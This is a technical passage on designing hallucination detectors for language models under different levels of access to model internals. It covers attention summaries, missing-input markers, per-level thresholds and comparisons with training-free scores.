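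Interfaces that return token probabilities usually give only the most likely candidates, which rules out some features. Alansari and colleagues use the lowest probability in the whole vocabulary, which a list of top candidates doesn't include. Entropy can't be calculated exactly either. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and the top three have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is 1.09 if the remaining 0.1 belongs to one token, but 2.13 if it is spread evenly over the other 31,997. An estimate from the top candidates therefore shouldn't be treated as equivalent to the exact entropies a detector was trained on.

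Finally, the developer may get only text, which an observer model can still process. Wang and Zhang (2026) note in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that many mainstream models are available only through interfaces that hide both logits and hidden states.

### Attention summaries without the attention matrix

Detectors usually need only a few summaries of the attention matrix. Volodichev and colleagues modified FlashAttention to compute these summaries while it processes the matrix in tiles, or shortly afterwards.

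The share of attention that goes to a supplied document shows how this works. Suppose a generated token attends to four tokens, the first three of which belong to the document. Before the software scales them to sum to 1, their attention weights are 1, 3, 4 and 2. FlashAttention processes them two at a time and already keeps a running total, which is 4 after the first tile and 10 after the second. The modified version keeps another total for the document tokens alone, which is 4 and then 8. The share is 8/10 = 0.8, and the software never has to hold all four weights at once. (The real software also rescales both totals as it goes, so that the numbers don't become too large.)

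Other summaries require more work.

| Summary | Detector that uses it | How the software computes it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attention on the document | Lookback Lens | One more running total |
| Attention to the previous token | RAUQ | One lookup per head and token |
| Attention that each token receives | INTRYGUE | A second pass over the tiles |
| Structure of the whole attention graph | TOHA | Needs the stored matrix |

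The third row needs a second pass because it adds up weights from many later tokens, each with its own total. Those totals are available only after the first pass.

Volodichev and colleagues measured the time and memory needed to compute the summaries for five published detectors in all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B on an H100 GPU. Processing time rose by 16% at 2,000 tokens and by 1.4% at 35,000. The summaries take five four-byte numbers per head, or 22.5 kibibytes per answer token. On one 7,200-token input that included 785 answer tokens, their method added 53 milliseconds and 23 mebibytes of memory. Computing the same summaries from stored weights, one layer at a time, added 501 milliseconds and 2.1 gibibytes.

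Short inputs benefit less, because the modified software added around 60 milliseconds to any input under about 600 tokens, mostly due to slow Python code. The much smaller Qwen3-0.6B had an overhead of about 170% at 2,000 tokens, although the whole pass still took under 100 milliseconds.

The two ways of computing a summary can also give different values. The usual method stores each weight at 16-bit precision, which introduces rounding errors. One summary, the effective number of tokens a head attends to, was typically about 12 on short inputs. In the worst condition Volodichev and colleagues tested, its average error was 5.3 with the stored weights and 0.006 with the modified software. A developer should therefore use the same method for training and deployment, or the detector's inputs may shift even though the model hasn't changed.

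The modified software also can't yet score tokens as the model generates them, because it processes a finished answer in one call. It doesn't support sliding-window attention, in which a token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens. The developer still needs the weights of the model that reads the text, so none of this recovers attention from a closed model.

### Scores with fewer inputs on one model

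Experiments on single models give some idea of how much each group of inputs contributes. Volodichev and colleagues trained separate detectors on different groups, using Qwen3-8B as an observer of other models' answers. The table gives the AUROCs of these detectors and of a classifier that uses only word frequencies in the answer.

| Inputs | RAGTruth questions | HaluBench | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
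| Word frequencies | 0.726 | 0.663 | 0.658 |
| Token probabilities | 0.765 | 0.680 | 0.703 |
| Hidden states from one layer | 0.862 | 0.846 | 0.804 |
| Hidden states and attention | 0.874 | 0.881 | 0.824 |

Most of the improvement comes from a single middle layer, so a developer who can read only that layer may lose little. Adding attention to the hidden states raised all three AUROCs, but the gain in F1 was statistically significant only on HaluBench. The detector that used only token probabilities did little better than one that used word frequencies. Those probabilities came from the observer, and probabilities from the model that wrote the answer could be more informative.

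Chuang and colleagues tested how many attention heads Lookback Lens needs on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They ranked the heads by the size of their weights in the full classifier, then trained new classifiers on the highest-ranked ones. They also trained classifiers on blocks of four layers, with 128 heads in each block. They tested every classifier on predefined spans from a different task than the one it was trained on.

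| Heads used | Questions, then summaries | Summaries, then questions |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 | 0.853 | 0.820 |
| Top 100 | 0.828 | 0.811 |
| Top 50 | 0.823 | 0.803 |
| Top 10 | 0.712 | 0.792 |
| Layers 13 to 16 | 0.812 | 0.782 |
| Layers 29 to 32 | 0.664 | 0.714 |

When the detector moves from questions to summaries, using only the top 100 heads keeps 93% of the full detector's margin above chance, and using only the top ten keeps 60%. The middle layers do nearly as well as the top 100 heads, but the last four layers do much worse than the middle layers with the same number of heads.

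Chuang and colleagues retrained the classifier for each subset of heads, so its weights could adjust to the missing ones. Their results therefore don't show what happens when a deployed detector loses some of its inputs. They also needed labelled answers and access to every head to find the top 100 heads. A developer with partial access to a new model couldn't repeat that ranking and wouldn't know which heads to record.

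Bar-Shalom and colleagues shrank ACT-ViT's input grid from 8 by 100 to 4 by 20. On HotpotQA with Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the AUROC from 0.88 to about 0.86, still well above the best linear probe's 0.806. The smaller version trained in about a minute.

The smaller grid still requires full access, because each of its values is a maximum over several layers and tokens. The experiment shows that a coarse summary of all the layers can be enough. If some layers were missing, the maxima would tend to be lower, as they are with fewer heads, so the detector would receive lower values than those it was trained on.

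### A design procedure

1. Sort the inputs into groups by the access they need, and put each group in a form that any model can supply.
2. Add a marker for each group that is 1 when the group is present and 0 when it is missing.
3. Train one detector with groups removed at random, or train a separate detector for each level of access.
4. Set a separate threshold for each level.
5. Compare each level's detector with the best training-free score on held-out model families. Use the training-free score unless the detector does better.

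For the first step, a reasonable order is text, then the probabilities of the top candidates, then hidden states, then attention summaries. The order isn't strict, because a developer may have attention summaries but only a few layers of hidden states. Anything available at one level is also available at higher levels, so a developer can use an observer model at every level.

### Why a zero can't stand for a missing value

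Software often fills in missing inputs with zeros, but zero can also be a real measurement. A log probability of 0 means that the model gave a token a probability of 1, so filling in zeros makes the model look completely certain. A lookback ratio of 0 means that an attention head put no weight on the document. If the developer has standardised the inputs, 0 means an average value, which is less misleading but still isn't the same as a missing one.

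*Modality Dropout for Multimodal Device Directed Speech Detection* (2023) marks missing inputs with impossible values instead. Its system combines several kinds of evidence to detect whether a person is speaking to a device. It replaces missing scores with −1 and fills missing vectors with −99999. Such extreme numbers can distort any average or scaling step that includes them. To avoid this, a detector can set each missing input to its average value and use a separate marker to show that it is missing.

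A marker isn't enough for a purely linear detector, because it lets the detector change its constant term but not its weights. Suppose the probability group and the attention group each supply one number, and hallucinated answers average one standard deviation above correct ones on both. If the two numbers have a correlation of 0.5 among answers of the same kind, the best weights are 0.67 each when both are present. When only one is present, its best weight is 1, because the other number no longer supplies some of the same information. A small neural network can learn to adjust the weight, and separate detectors avoid the problem.

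The marker can also reveal which model wrote an answer. Suppose the training data has attention summaries for a model that gets 57% of its answers wrong but not for one that gets 15% wrong. A detector could learn that missing attention summaries mean the answer is probably correct. It would then underestimate the risk for any new model without attention summaries. To prevent this, the developer should record every group for all the source models and remove groups at random, regardless of which model wrote the answer or whether it was correct.

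### One detector or several

*ModDrop* (2015) introduced a version of random removal for recognising gestures from several input channels. It drops whole channels during training, both to help the system cope with missing channels later and to stop it from relying on accidental combinations of them. The ideal training objective adds up the errors for every combination of channels, and random removal approximates this by using one combination at a time. Four groups have 15 non-empty combinations, but a developer who expects only three levels of access can save training time by sampling just those three.

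Studies on images, video and speech conflict on whether this training lowers performance when nothing is missing. *CoLA* (2024), which finds the most prominent objects in pairs of images of different types, reports that ordinary random removal helps with missing inputs but significantly lowers performance when both images are present. To avoid this, it adds new parameters in a second stage of training with incomplete inputs. These parameters have no effect at first, so the system keeps what it learned from complete inputs. *Self-attention fusion for audiovisual emotion recognition with incomplete data* (2022) reports that random removal improved performance even when both sound and video were available.

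*Input Dropout for Spatially Aligned Modalities* (2020) reports that, in several image tasks, training with an extra input, such as a depth map, that was sometimes missing improved results even when that input was never available at test time. A developer might similarly train a detector on open models, sometimes removing the hidden states, and then use it on a closed model that returns only probabilities. The benefit may not carry over, because a depth map and a photograph show the same scene in the same coordinates, whereas separately trained language models use different coordinates.

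Separate detectors are simpler when there are only a few levels of access. In *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) use one procedure to build three. Their white-box detector uses the model's hidden states and features based on probability and entropy, and their gray-box detector drops the hidden states. For a black-box model, they use an open model as an observer. Each detector learns weights suited to its own inputs, and none needs markers. But the developer must prepare a detector for every combination of inputs in advance.

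Neither approach prepares a detector for a new model, so the developer still has to hold out models during training or testing, as CHORD does.

### An example with three levels

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has labelled answers from three model families and holds out each family in turn. The table shows AUROC on the held-out families.

| Method | Access needed | Family 1 | Family 2 | Family 3 | Average |
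|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector using internals and probabilities | White-box | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Detector using probabilities | Gray-box | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Mean token probability | Gray-box | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Observer's perplexity | Black-box | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

With white-box access, the developer uses the trained detector, which beats mean token probability on every family. With only token probabilities, the developer uses their mean, because the trained detector beats the mean on one family but does worse on average. With only text, the developer uses the observer's perplexity.

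These three scores need different thresholds, even after each is converted to an estimated probability of hallucination. A less informative score rarely justifies a high estimate, so few answers exceed a high cut-off. The next table compares a shared cut-off of 0.8 with separate thresholds that each give 10% false positives. It assumes that half the answers are hallucinated and that the scores follow bell curves with the average AUROCs above.

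| Access | Recall at 0.8 | False positives at 0.8 | Recall at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 28% | 4% | 46% |
| Gray-box | 7% | 1% | 29% |
| Black-box | 1% | 0.2% | 23% |

With the shared threshold, a user who moved to a text-only model would see almost no warnings and might conclude that the new model rarely hallucinates. Separate thresholds keep the false positive rate the same and make the loss of recall visible. The developer can set them using correct answers from the held-out families, but should check them on the new model, where the detector's scores may have shifted.

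Suppose the new model says that Toronto is the capital of Canada. The white-box detector might flag this answer even though its mean token probability looks normal. The answer would then trigger a warning with white-box access but not with token probabilities alone. Recording the level of access with each score lets the developer tell a change in the model's behaviour from a change in the available inputs.

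### When to use a training-free score

The HaluBench test mentioned earlier shows why a trained detector shouldn't be the default choice. Volodichev and colleagues adjusted several attention detectors on one of its six sources and tested them on the other five. They used the first source to choose a layer for LLM-Check, which measures how strongly tokens attend to themselves, and to choose which heads to use for TOHA and a simplified version of Lookback Lens. INTRYGUE needed labels only to choose how many heads to use, and RAUQ needed no adjustment.

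On average, INTRYGUE lost at most 0.01 AUROC on the other sources, LLM-Check lost 0.05 and TOHA lost 0.06. RAUQ averaged 0.66 over the six sources. The simplified Lookback Lens, which used at most ten heads chosen with about 150 labelled answers, lost an average of 0.15 and fell to 0.51, near chance. A small set of heads that works on one dataset may therefore fail on another, even within the same model.

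Training-free scores can fail too. INTRYGUE scored between 0.38 and 0.41 on DROP, whose questions often require arithmetic, whichever source the researchers used to adjust the score. No method exceeded 0.53 on questions about company filings. If nothing clearly beats chance on the held-out families, the system should return no score for that level, because users may trust an uninformative number.

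The comparison in step 5 should include every training-free method available at that level of access. Attention summaries allow RAUQ, and text alone allows methods that ask the model for further answers. Wang and Zhang found that black-box methods that compare candidate answers generally work well, and that combining several uncertainty signals works well under most conditions. These methods can require the model to generate more text, so the developer may accept a slightly weaker detector to avoid this.

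With only three or four held-out families, a small average lead could easily be due to chance. A sensible rule is to use the trained detector only if it has a higher average and doesn't fall far behind on any family. The developer has to fix both the detector and this rule before looking at labelled answers from the new model.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a detector on several models and then removed its inputs step by step on a model not used in training. Liu, Pan and colleagues train a separate detector for each of the three levels. The speech study removes 30% of the inputs at random after training, but the remaining inputs come from systems that were used in training.

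A suitable experiment would use at least four model families and record every group of inputs for every answer. The researchers would hold out one family and use the others to train both a single detector, with inputs randomly removed during training, and a separate detector for each level of access. They would then score the same held-out answers first with all inputs, then without attention, without some of the layers, and finally with only the top token probabilities. An observer would provide the text-only result. At each step, the researchers would report AUROC, recall and false positives at the frozen threshold, along with the best training-free score.

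They would also need to test the detector on familiar models with the same inputs removed, using new questions, to separate the effect of missing inputs from that of a new model. The results might look like these invented AUROCs.

| | All inputs | Token probabilities only |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar model | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| New model | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Here, the internal features add 0.12 on a familiar model but only 0.04 on a new one, so two thirds of their benefit doesn't transfer. If the new model scored 0.66 with all inputs and 0.70 with probabilities alone, the internal features would be lowering the score, and the developer should ignore them even when they are available.
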